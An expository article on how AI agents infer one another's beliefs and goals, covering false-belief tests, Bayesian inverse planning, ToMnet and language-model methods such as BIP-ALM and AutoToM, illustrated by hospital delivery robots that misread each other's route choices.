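# Inferring other agents' goals and beliefs in multi-agent AI systems, and how mistaken attributions spread

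## What inferring another agent's mind involves

Inferring another agent's mind means working out what it wants and believes from what it does and says. People do this constantly. Robots and software agents that work alongside others face the same task, because one agent can seldom inspect another's program or memory. An agent that misreads another may also act on its mistake while a third agent is watching.

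Suppose that a red, a blue and a green delivery robot carry supplies through a hospital. Two corridors lead from the loading bay to the wards, a short one and a longer one that passes the charging station. The red robot takes the long corridor because its battery is low and it is going to charge. The blue robot, a few metres behind, sees this and wrongly concludes that red believes the short corridor is blocked. Blue takes the long corridor too, the green robot sees blue turn and follows it, and the short corridor stays empty all morning.

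In this story, blue is the observer, which infers the mental states of red, the target. A mental state here is a belief, goal or intention that an observer ascribes to a target because doing so helps predict what the target will do, whether or not the target is conscious. A belief is something the agent takes to be true and acts on, even if it is false. A goal is an outcome the agent acts to bring about. A policy is the rule that determines the agent's actions from its beliefs and goal.

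An observer who knows an agent's policy can use it to predict actions from the agent's mind (forward prediction) or to infer the mind from actions (inverse inference), which is harder. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes forward prediction as a strategy he calls the "intentional stance". The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Red's policy at the fork fits in a small table.

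| Red's belief about the short corridor | Red wants to deliver | Red wants to charge |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear | Short corridor | Long corridor |
| It is blocked | Long corridor | Long corridor |

Each combination of belief and goal leads red to exactly one route, but three of the four combinations lead to the long corridor. Seeing red take it therefore lets blue rule out only one combination, even if blue knows red's policy perfectly. If red had taken the short corridor, blue would have learned both red's belief and its goal. To choose among the three combinations that fit the long corridor, blue has to weigh how often batteries run low against how often corridors get blocked.

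In everyday life too, the same behaviour can fit different mental states. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, give the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it. We infer that he is hungry and looking for food, which is a sensible guess, but a man checking whether there is milk would make the same movements. Dennett's essay opens with Somerset Maugham's tale of a servant in Baghdad who mistakes a gesture by Death for a threat and flees to Samarra. Death had gestured only in surprise at seeing him in Baghdad, because the two had an appointment that night in Samarra.

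### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict their behaviour. Mao and colleagues' definition also includes recognising that these states may differ from one's own, which is the most difficult part.

Psychologists use a short story to test whether children can infer what someone else believes. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Leslie (2000) points out that this prediction depends on both Sally's belief about where the marble is and her desire to have it. If she no longer wanted the marble, she would have no reason to look for it.

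The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could have answered correctly by naming the marble's location, without considering what Sally believes. Once Anne has moved it, a child who does this wrongly answers "the box". This error is egocentric projection, in which the observer attributes its own belief to the target instead of inferring the target's. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin to understand false beliefs at around three or four, but the ability becomes fully stable only at five or six.

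Bloom and German (2000) stress that the false-belief task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of a failure to understand false beliefs than it seems. The child has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the marble being moved, and remember where it was and where it is now. Experimenters therefore add two control questions, about where the marble was at the start and where it really is, to check that the child has kept track of the events.

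Researchers have also used the design with artificial agents. In one version that Mao and colleagues describe, a simulated agent on a grid prefers blue objects. The experimenters make it visit another square first, move the blue object, and then ask whether the agent will head for the old location or the new one.

Beliefs can be classified by order. A first-order belief is about the world, such as the belief that the marble is in the basket. A second-order belief is about someone's first-order belief, such as a child's belief that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Each further order adds another layer, and all orders above the first are called higher-order. These labels can mislead because psychologists often call the Sally and Anne story a first-order test, after the belief Sally holds, although the child has to form a second-order belief. A fact is common knowledge if everyone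 knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The child in this test has seen where the marble is, so she only has to infer what Sally believes. At the fork, by contrast, blue did not know whether the corridor was clear, and it used the belief it attributed to red as evidence. When an observer infers another agent's beliefs to learn about the world, a mistake about that agent can also make the observer wrong about everything the agent seemed to know.

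### What it means to ascribe a belief to a machine

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. He considers it legitimate when the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, saying that red believes the short corridor is clear tells us what it would tell us about a human porter, namely that red will plan routes through the corridor and won't expect a parked trolley there.

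McCarthy thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a program even for someone who has its complete listing, because the program's current state is usually hidden and a faithful simulation might run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs also makes faults easier to find, since an engineer can first diagnose a false belief and then read only enough of the code to see how it arose. He granted that ascription is most straightforward for simple devices of known structure, such as thermostats, but held that it is most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely. Agents usually have this kind of incomplete knowledge of one another. McCarthy's example was a trip-planning program, which would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airlines' reservation computers to get information and cooperation from them.

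Philosophers disagree about whether a machine has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and holds that any system it predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the dispute. Beliefs and desires are "propositional attitudes", meaning attitudes towards a proposition such as "it is hot outside". He proposes a broader class, generalized propositional attitudes, which a system can have whether or not it has a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. This broader notion is enough for an observer that wants to predict what another agent will do.

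The attitude the observer ascribes still matters a great deal. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a disaster has happened is very different from one that has the disaster as its goal. Likewise, "the corridor is blocked" could be what a robot believes, or what a robot carrying barriers is trying to bring about.

Language-model agents, which are large language models set up to pursue a task over several steps, seem to have more tangible beliefs and goals. Some of them keep a running written memory, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) identifies the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P as a declarative sentence in that memory with P as its content. Goals can be equally explicit. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. But an agent may not act in line with what is written in its memory. It might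 have "the corridor is blocked" there and still plan routes through the corridor. Philosophers who define belief by how an agent is disposed to act would then doubt that it believes the sentence, and Dennett warns more generally against taking sentences stored in the head as the model for all belief.

An outside observer can often apply only the behavioural test. Chalmers recalls two versions of radical interpretation, a philosophical project that works out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person, while Donald Davidson allowed only behaviour. An engineer with access to red's memory can work as Lewis proposed, but blue, watching from a few metres behind, can use only red's behaviour, as in Davidson's version.

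### Three mistakes that look alike

By the end of the morning the hospital's robots have made three separate mistakes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What the mistake is about | In the hospital | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Blue believes that the short corridor is blocked, and it is clear | Looking down the corridor |
| What another agent believes | Blue believes that red believes the corridor is blocked, and red believes it is clear | Asking red what it believes |
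| Why another agent believes it | Green believes that blue has seen an obstruction, and blue has only watched red | Asking blue how it knows |

A misattributed belief is one that an observer ascribes to a target but the target does not hold. Blue misattributed a belief to red, and this error does not depend on the state of the corridor. If a trolley had rolled into the corridor that morning, blue would have been right about the corridor but still wrong about red. Conversely, if red had been working from last week's map, which showed the corridor as closed, blue could have inferred red's belief correctly and still formed a false belief about the building. Whole groups can also misattribute beliefs. In pluralistic ignorance, most members privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it.

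Green's mistake is the easiest to miss, because green is right that blue believes the corridor is blocked. Green is wrong about why blue believes it, and the reason determines how strong the belief is as evidence. The two robots taking the long way seem to be two witnesses to the blockage, but neither has looked down the corridor.

Dennett's rules for ascribing beliefs suggest asking how red could have learned of an obstruction, which would have helped. By default, he credits a system with the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone falsely believes something because he truly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones wasn't trying to deceive him. True beliefs have histories too, so an observer can check whether an agent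 had any way to acquire them. If red had not been near the corridor and had received no message about it, the low battery should have started to look like the better explanation.

### Why cooperation depends on these inferences

A wrong guess about another agent's mind may only add a few minutes' detour through a hospital, but in other settings it deprives both sides of the benefit of working together, even when their interests do not conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, and would like Row to choose it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as they both work on the same one. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

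| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row chooses, so Column will choose C. If Row knows this, Row also chooses C and each gets 1. Suppose instead that Row does not know Column's preferences and assigns probability *p* to Column choosing C. Row then expects *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) from C and 1 − *p* from D, so C is the better choice only if *p* is above 11/21, or about 52%. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose either option, Row will therefore choose D. Column still chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Each would have received 1 if Row had known Column's preferences.

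Row doesn't need to consider what Column believes about Row, because C is better for Column whatever Row does. Such beliefs do matter in the Stag Hunt, which Dafoe and colleagues take up next. Two hunters who both go after the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes after it alone gets −1.2, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Each should choose the stag only if it is at least 55% confident that the other will. The other is making the same calculation, so each needs a view of what the other expects of it, and they can both end up hunting hare even when they know all the payoffs.

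Dafoe and colleagues largely accept that an agent can cooperate without inferring its partner's mind, as long as it knows the partner's strategy. This knowledge need not come from reasoning, since players on a sports team can learn to coordinate through training. But most games have far too many possible strategies to learn from behaviour alone, agents can't observe each other's strategies directly, and they may have reasons to misrepresent them. Knowing the causes of behaviour also helps an agent predict what another will do in new situations. If blue had only recorded that red turns towards the long corridor, its prediction would have failed as soon as red had a full battery.

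Deeper insight into another agent's mind does not always help. Dafoe and colleagues cite the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. When two players repeat the game a fixed number of times, each can reason backward from the last round, where there is no future cooperation to protect. If they know the number of rounds, know that they both know it, and so on through enough levels, this reasoning leads them to defect from the first round. With fewer levels of knowledge about each other, they cannot extend the reasoning back to the first round, and some cooperation can survive.

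## Inferring goals and beliefs by inverting a model of planning

Three combinations of belief and goal would have led red to take the long corridor, and blue settled on one without comparing how likely they were. Inverse planning is a way to compare them. The observer assumes that the target plans its actions to reach a goal, works out what a planner with each possible goal and belief would do, and favours the combinations most likely to have produced the behaviour it saw. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of what a graphics program does. Many scenes could have produced the same image. Many goals and beliefs could likewise have produced the same actions, so the observer needs some prior idea of which ones are common.

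### The calculation at the fork

Suppose that red delivers its supplies to a parcel room on the wards, which it can reach by either corridor. Blue starts with a probability of 0.8 that red wants the parcel room and 0.2 that it wants the charger. Blue also starts with a probability of 0.1 that red believes the short corridor is blocked, whatever red's goal is. These made-up figures are blue's priors, or its probabilities before it sees what red does.

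Blue also needs likelihoods, the probabilities that red would take the long corridor under each combination. So far red has always followed its policy, but robots sometimes deviate from theirs. Suppose red takes the long corridor with probability 0.1 if it wants the parcel room and believes the short corridor is clear, and with probability 0.9 under every other combination. By Bayes' rule, blue multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products, 0.324, so that the results add up to 1.

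| Red's goal | Red's belief about the short corridor | Prior | Likelihood of the long corridor | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel room | Clear | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.22 |
| Parcel room | Blocked | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.22 |
| Charger | Clear | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.50 |
| Charger | Blocked | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.06 |

The two "blocked" rows add up to about 0.28. Red's turn has made it more likely that red believes the corridor is blocked. However, the most probable single explanation is still the true one, that red wants to charge and believes the corridor is clear.

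Now suppose blue never considers that a robot might want to charge. The parcel room then has a prior of 1, and the two remaining products, 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, are equal, so blue puts the probability that red believes the corridor is blocked at 0.50. Blue's arithmetic is correct and its only mistake is about red's goals, but this makes it misjudge red's beliefs, because a false belief is one of the few explanations left. The error gets worse if blue trusts red more. If blue thinks red takes the sensible route 99% of the time, the probability rises to 0.92 when blue ignores the charger, compared with 0.35 when blue considers it.

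It would have helped blue to watch a little longer. The long corridor passes the charging station, and if only robots that want to charge stop there, seeing red stop brings the probability of "believes blocked" back down to 0.1. If red drives past, charging no longer explains its route, and the probability rises to 0.50. The method infers goals and beliefs together because what blue learns about red's goal changes what it should conclude about red's belief.

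### How a model of planning supplies the probabilities

The example assumed likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.9. An observer would normally compute them from a model of how the target plans. For a target that cannot see everything, the usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has six parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Where red is, and whether the short corridor is blocked |
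| *A* | The actions available to the agent | Driving on, turning, stopping |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | Driving into a blocked corridor leaves red stuck at the obstruction |
| *R* | The reward for each state and action | A gain for reaching the goal and a small cost for every metre |
| *Ω* | The observations the agent might receive | Camera images with or without a trolley in them |
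| *O* | The probability of each observation in each state | From the corridor's entrance red would probably see a trolley, and from round the corner it could not |

An agent in a POMDP acts on a belief *b*, which assigns a probability *b*(*s*) to each state *s*. After it takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, its new belief *b*′ in each possible new state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

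The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent still has to scale the results to add up to 1. The sum over all old states *s* predicts the state after the action. The factor *O* then gives more weight to states in which the agent would have been likely to observe *o*.

The agent next has to choose an action. Let *Q*(*b*, *a*, *g*) be the total reward that an agent with belief *b* and goal *g* can expect if it takes action *a* now and plans well afterwards. A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest *Q*. An observer that expected perfection would have to rule out every goal for which the target had taken even one wasted step. Most models therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more probable but not certain:

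P(*a* | *b*, *g*) = exp(*β Q*(*b*, *a*, *g*)) / Σₐ′ exp(*β Q*(*b*, *a*′, *g*))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *a*′, so the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter *β* sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At *β* = 0 it picks at random, and when *β* is large it almost always picks the best one. The probabilities depend only on differences in *Q*. In the example, the odds between the two corridors are 9 to 1, so *β* times the difference in *Q* must equal the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If the wrong corridor adds two minutes to red's trip and each minute reduces the reward by one unit, *β* is about 1.1.

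The observer can now work backwards. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the calculation for a single action, which in the symbols used here is

P(*b*₀, *b*₁, *g*, *o*, *s* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*₁, *g*) × P(*b*₁ | *o*, *b*₀) × P(*o* | *s*) × P(*b*₀, *g*, *s*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the observer's prior over the target's initial belief *b*₀, its goal *g* and the state of the world *s*. Next come the probability that the target observes *o* in that state and the probability that *o* changes its belief from *b*₀ to *b*₁. The first factor is the Boltzmann policy, the probability that a target with belief *b*₁ and goal *g* takes the action *a*. For a longer path, the observer repeats the observation, belief update and action steps for each action,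 carrying the updated belief forward. To get the probability of one belief, it adds up the results over all the goals, observations and states that go with that belief. The calculation at the fork left out the two middle factors because blue assigned a probability directly to what red believed.

### How closely the method matches human judgement

Psychologists developed these models to explain how people understand each other, so most tests compare the models' inferences with those of human observers. The 2009 study by Baker and colleagues used agents that see everything, so their beliefs always match the world and observers only have to infer their goals. Sixteen people watched animations of "aliens" moving through a simple maze with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another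 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point.

The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of three planning models and a rule of thumb. The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the observer assumes about the target | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
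| It may have a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards (rule of thumb) | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model, because on most paths the last move reveals the goal. Their predictions differed mainly where the last few moves fitted both A and B. If the alien had walked round the wall even though a gap offered a short cut to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They were considering what the alien would have done if it had wanted B, which the rule of thumb leaves out.

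The 2017 study by Baker and colleagues extended the approach to infer beliefs as well as goals. In one example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although that truck never appears in the scene.

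Sixteen participants watched scenarios of this kind and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Over the 73 scenarios in the analysis, the POMDP model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 and roughly zero when the modeled student always knew where the trucks were, and to 0.75 and 0.10 when he didn't mind how far he walked. So the model matches what people infer about beliefs only if the student has limited sight and prefers shorter walks.

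People's ratings of desires differed mainly between seven broad types of scenario, and the model's 0.91 mostly reflects those differences. Within a type, its finer predictions did not track the ratings. A formula based only on the student's movements matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), though it needed ten fitted weights and did worse on desires (0.62).

In a second experiment, 176 people could not see three food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. The model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula. Blue attempted the same kind of inference at the fork.

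Movement cues fail more clearly when an agent must take other steps before approaching its goal. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used a puzzle in which a player collects coloured keys, some hidden in boxes, to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. The player knows what is in the boxes, but observers do not. If a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, observers conclude that the player does not believe there is a blue key in it. Across 18 such puzzles and 100 participants, inverse planning correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. The correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04 for a model that expected the player always to move closer to the gem.

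People do not report every belief they infer. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, asked 41 participants to rank three statements about a player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. The rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with a measure of whether the belief had caused the player's actions, but only 0.36 with the probability that the statement was true. All the statements were plausible, so probability had less room to affect the rankings. Still, someone describing red's turn is more likely to mention a blocked corridor than red's belief that it is in a hospital, even though red almost certainly holds that belief.

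All these correlations measure how closely the method's inferences match people's judgments, and people may make the same mistakes as the method. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to act rationally in settings where those others do not.

### Targets that plan badly

A Boltzmann-rational target has worked out the value of every action, and its only kind of mistake is occasionally failing to take the best one. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that this model cannot explain how people lock themselves out of their homes, since someone who had thought through every consequence would almost never leave the keys behind.

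Alanqary and colleagues build on a model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which the target thinks a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again. The observer does not know how far ahead the target looks, so the model draws the limit at random for each plan. The target's search is also noisy, so it sometimes explores an unpromising route first. Alanqary and colleagues keep these planning mistakes in their model and add slips of action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "paer" when the aim is "pear".

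In one example, a player wants a red gem behind two locked doors, but uses its only key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck. Human observers recognise that the player wants the red gem as soon as the first door opens, even though they can see that the plan will fail. The bounded model makes the same inference. The Boltzmann model shifts towards a yellow gem, the only one the player can still reach without a key, because it assumes that a player who wanted the red gem would have foreseen the problem.

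The bounded model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people across 16 paths through puzzles of this kind. It matched people best on paths with planning mistakes. When the player had only taken a few false steps, its extra flexibility made it do slightly worse than models that allow only for slips of action.

The same problem could arise at the fork if red looks only a few metres ahead and turns into the long corridor because its entrance is closer. If blue assumes that red planned the whole route, it may wrongly infer that red believes the other corridor is obstructed. Allowing for short-sighted planning gives blue another explanation, but it also makes each action weaker evidence of what red believes. A later section discusses whether behaviour alone can ever distinguish bad planning from unusual goals.

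### What the method costs to compute

The observer has to solve the target's planning problem for every goal and belief it considers, and finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general. Baker and colleagues could use approximate solutions because their scenes were small. In the food-cart experiment, the carts' positions and opening times allowed only 24 possible worlds, but the model still needed a plan for each combination of world and initial belief.

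The number of hypotheses grows quickly. Suppose that three boxes can each be empty, hold a red key or hold a blue key. That gives 27 arrangements, and with four possible goals the observer has 108 combinations to track. With ten boxes it has 236,196. These counts assume that the target knows what is in the boxes. The 2024 puzzles of Ying and colleagues made the same assumption, which made it possible to enumerate every combination and update its weight after each action. If the target can be wrong, the observer has to track what the target believes separately from what is true, which raises the count for three boxes from 108 to 2,916 even if the target is always certain of one arrangement.

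A particle filter limits the work by tracking only a sample of hypotheses. Each "particle" is one guess about the target's goal and current plan. After every action, the observer gives more weight to the particles that predicted it. Alanqary and colleagues used 300 particles for the gem puzzles and 500 for the spelling task, and averaged ten runs. Short-sighted targets can also reduce the work, because simulating a few steps of search takes less computation than finding the value of every state. But a particle filter cannot recover a goal that the observer never included, so if blue has no particles in which red wants to charge, adding more particles for other goals won't help.

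### Where the target's beliefs come from

Gurney and Marsella (2026) argue in *The Theory of Mind Utility* that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as inputs, when the real problem is to work out how the target came to hold them. They say an observer should ask what the target has encountered, in what order, from whom, and how credible each source was.

In their example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate" and Sam cannot see inside. If she has only read the label, she will believe the bag contains chocolate, but if a trusted friend has already told her that it contains popcorn and to ignore the label, she will believe the friend. In their proposal, the observer builds a small graph of the people, pieces of information and beliefs involved, and checks whether the target's behaviour makes sense given the graph. The observer accepts a graph that fits well enough. If none does, it gives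 less weight next time to the relationships used in the failed attempt.

The objection is right about the 2009 maze model, whose targets see everything and have no separate beliefs. But Gurney and Marsella also cite *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), which models beliefs and desires jointly. The objection is too strong for the food-truck model, whose formula has one factor for what the student could see from where he stood and another for how seeing it changed his belief. The 2025 model of Ying and colleagues likewise updates a player's belief, which may be false, when the player opens a box. Gurney and Marsella grant that Bayesian models handle false beliefs by varying what the target can perceive. Their more defensible complaint is that perception is only one source of belief.

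A POMDP can in principle also model beliefs that come from messages, because a message is a kind of observation. Suppose that red is 10% confident that the corridor is blocked and then receives a message reporting an obstruction. If a careful dispatcher sends this message 90% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 1% of the time when it is clear, red's confidence should rise to 91%. If the sender is instead a robot with a faulty sensor, which reports an obstruction 90% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 30% of the time when it is clear, red's confidence should rise only to 25%. The observation function can therefore represent how credible a source is. But the targets in the food-truck and key experiments learned only by looking, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method handles testimony.

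The objection applies more strongly to the prior over initial beliefs, which represents everything that happened to the target before the observer started watching. Baker and colleagues spread this prior roughly evenly over the possible beliefs. That is reasonable for a stranger on a campus, but it can ignore useful information about a colleague. If blue knew that red had no way of learning about an obstruction, it might have lowered its prior for "believes blocked" from 0.1 to 0.01. The posterior after red's turn would then have been about 0.03 instead of 0.28.

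Gurney and Marsella also distinguish a false belief from having no belief at all, and point out that a POMDP cannot easily represent the latter. An agent in a POMDP assigns some probability to every state in the model, so the model can represent a robot that is unsure whether the short corridor is clear, but cannot easily represent one that doesn't know the corridor exists.

There is still little evidence for their alternative. They collected no data from participants, and used a simulation to show that the definitions fit together. In the popcorn case, the simulation gave the wrong answer only when it included neither Sam's trust in her friend nor the friend's instruction to ignore the label. Its scoring ignored the order in which Sam received the information, so it did not test one of the theory's central claims. The measure of confidence also has to be interpreted carefully, because it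 rises when several explanations fit the behaviour well. At the fork, a low battery and a blocked corridor would both explain red's turn, so blue could be highly confident that the turn was intelligible without knowing which explanation was right.

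## Inferring mental states with neural networks and language models

Inverse planning requires someone to specify the target's possible goals and beliefs and how it plans. This is feasible for a maze or three food trucks, but *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising what people intend, notes that this requirement keeps Bayesian methods from handling open-ended instructions in ordinary language. Researchers have instead tried training a neural network to predict agents' behaviour from examples, using a language model to supply the hypotheses and probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, and asking a language model for the answer directly.

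### Learning to predict agents from examples

A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights. Training on examples sets their values. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of agents moving around small grids. ToMnet received recordings of an agent's past episodes and the start of a new one, and predicted what the agent would do next. The researchers did not build in the assumption that agents have goals or make plans.

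ToMnet consists of three networks that are trained together. The character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists up to form an embedding, which summarises what is distinctive about the agent, such as which object it prefers. The mental-state net produces a similar summary of the current episode so far. The prediction net uses both summaries and the current layout of the grid to predict the probability of each next action, which object the agent will probably take, and which squares it will probably visit. The researchers did not specify what the summaries should contain.

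The weights act as a prior because they capture what the agents in the training population have in common. The embedding adds what the observer has learned about one agent. For simple agents that moved at random according to fixed tendencies, ToMnet's predictions came close to the best that Bayes' rule allows. But a network trained on one kind of agent made worse predictions about other kinds. If blue had learned only from robots that never need charging, it would probably misread red just as it did when its list of goals left out charging, and an engineer would have no list in which to find the omission.

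The researchers also tested ToMnet on agents that had learned to act by trial and error, using 120 for training and another 120 for testing. Some agents were blind, some saw a small window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet could distinguish these kinds by their past behaviour. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups, previously unknown to the researchers, that followed walls in opposite directions.

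To test whether ToMnet could attribute false beliefs to agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the Sally and Anne story on the grid. An agent saw its preferred blue object but had to visit another square before returning for it. When it reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see the swap only if it happened within two squares; otherwise it tended to head back to where it had last seen the blue object. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would change course after a swap they could see and carry on after one they could not. ToMnet had access to the whole grid, so if it had projected its own knowledge onto the agents, it would have predicted that they would go to the object's new location either way. It also predicted that distant swaps would affect agents slightly, so it had not learned exactly how far they could see. The results were much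 the same when the training data contained no swaps, so ToMnet had not simply memorised how agents react to them.

Predicting how an agent will act on a false belief is different from stating the belief. To get ToMnet to state beliefs, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. They doubted this would scale because it requires access to other agents' beliefs during training. The reports also did not affect what the agents did, so ToMnet could have learned to predict a report that did not match the belief behind an agent's actions.

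### Using a language model inside Bayes' rule

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. If the text describes a situation, a goal and a belief, the model can estimate how likely a person with that goal and belief is to take a given action. The observer can use this estimate instead of solving the target's planning problem for every hypothesis about the target's goal and belief.

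In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in a method called BIP-ALM. They tested it on 600 questions about people searching for things in simulated homes. Each question comes with a video, a written description and two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right.

In one question, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that contains two cupcakes and a plate. If she has been trying to get a water glass, is it more likely that she thinks (a) there is one in the microwave or (b) there isn't? The correct answer is (a), because she would have little reason to open the microwave if she thought it held no glass. BIP-ALM reaches this answer in four steps.

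1. A vision program extracts the objects and their positions from the video. GPT-4 turns the written description into short statements, such as "in(cupcake, microwave)".
2. The method merges these into one record of the scene and Elizabeth's actions. It assumes that she initially considered every location equally likely, and updates her belief according to what she could see.
3. GPT-4 turns the question into two hypotheses. In both, Elizabeth wants a water glass, but only in (a) does she believe that there is one in the microwave.
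4. A small language model estimates how likely she would be to open the microwave under each hypothesis. The probability is 1.82 times as high under (a), so the method chooses (a).

Elizabeth's earlier actions don't help decide between the hypotheses, because both give her the same goal. If the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand, a ratio of 1.82 would put the probability of (a) at about 65%. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly, it chose (b), which matches what was really in the microwave.

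The small model had received extra training, or fine-tuning, on 1,000 simulated videos with records of each person's goals and beliefs. With Llama 2 as the small model, fine-tuning raised BIP-ALM's score from 59.7% to 76.7%.

Language models can take over other parts of the calculation too. *CEMIR vs. FISER* describes CLIPS, a system in which a language model scores how likely a person would be to give a particular instruction under each possible plan. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model lists the other actions a person could have taken. Experimenters usually supply this list, although it can strongly affect the inference. At the fork, red's turn was informative only because red could have taken the short corridor. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the same approach to a robot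 that works on a construction task with a person. A language model predicts what the person would do, from their own viewpoint, under each goal they might have, and compares these predictions with what they did.

### Letting the method choose its own model of the target

BIP-ALM's designers still decide what to include in the model of the target. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision too. It starts with the simplest model that might answer the question, and a language model proposes a few hypotheses and estimates the probabilities. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable, such as the target's goal, or considers an earlier action.

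In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging a bouquet with them. AutoToM's first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh, because it is unclear whether she has seen the damage. AutoToM then adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of using these roses, and the probability rises to 0.97.

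AutoToM decides when to stop by calculating

*U* = −*H* − 0.02*n*

where *n* is the number of mental variables in the model and *H* is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. It stops once *U* reaches −0.693. With three mental variables, as in the second model of Kavya, a two-way answer passes once its probability reaches about 67%.

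This rule checks whether the answer is confident, not whether it is correct. When blue ignored the charger, it gave "believes blocked" a probability of 0.92 or 0.50, depending on how much it trusted red. AutoToM would accept 0.92 and stop, but would revise its model at 0.50. The rule can therefore catch a missing explanation only when the omission leaves the observer unsure.

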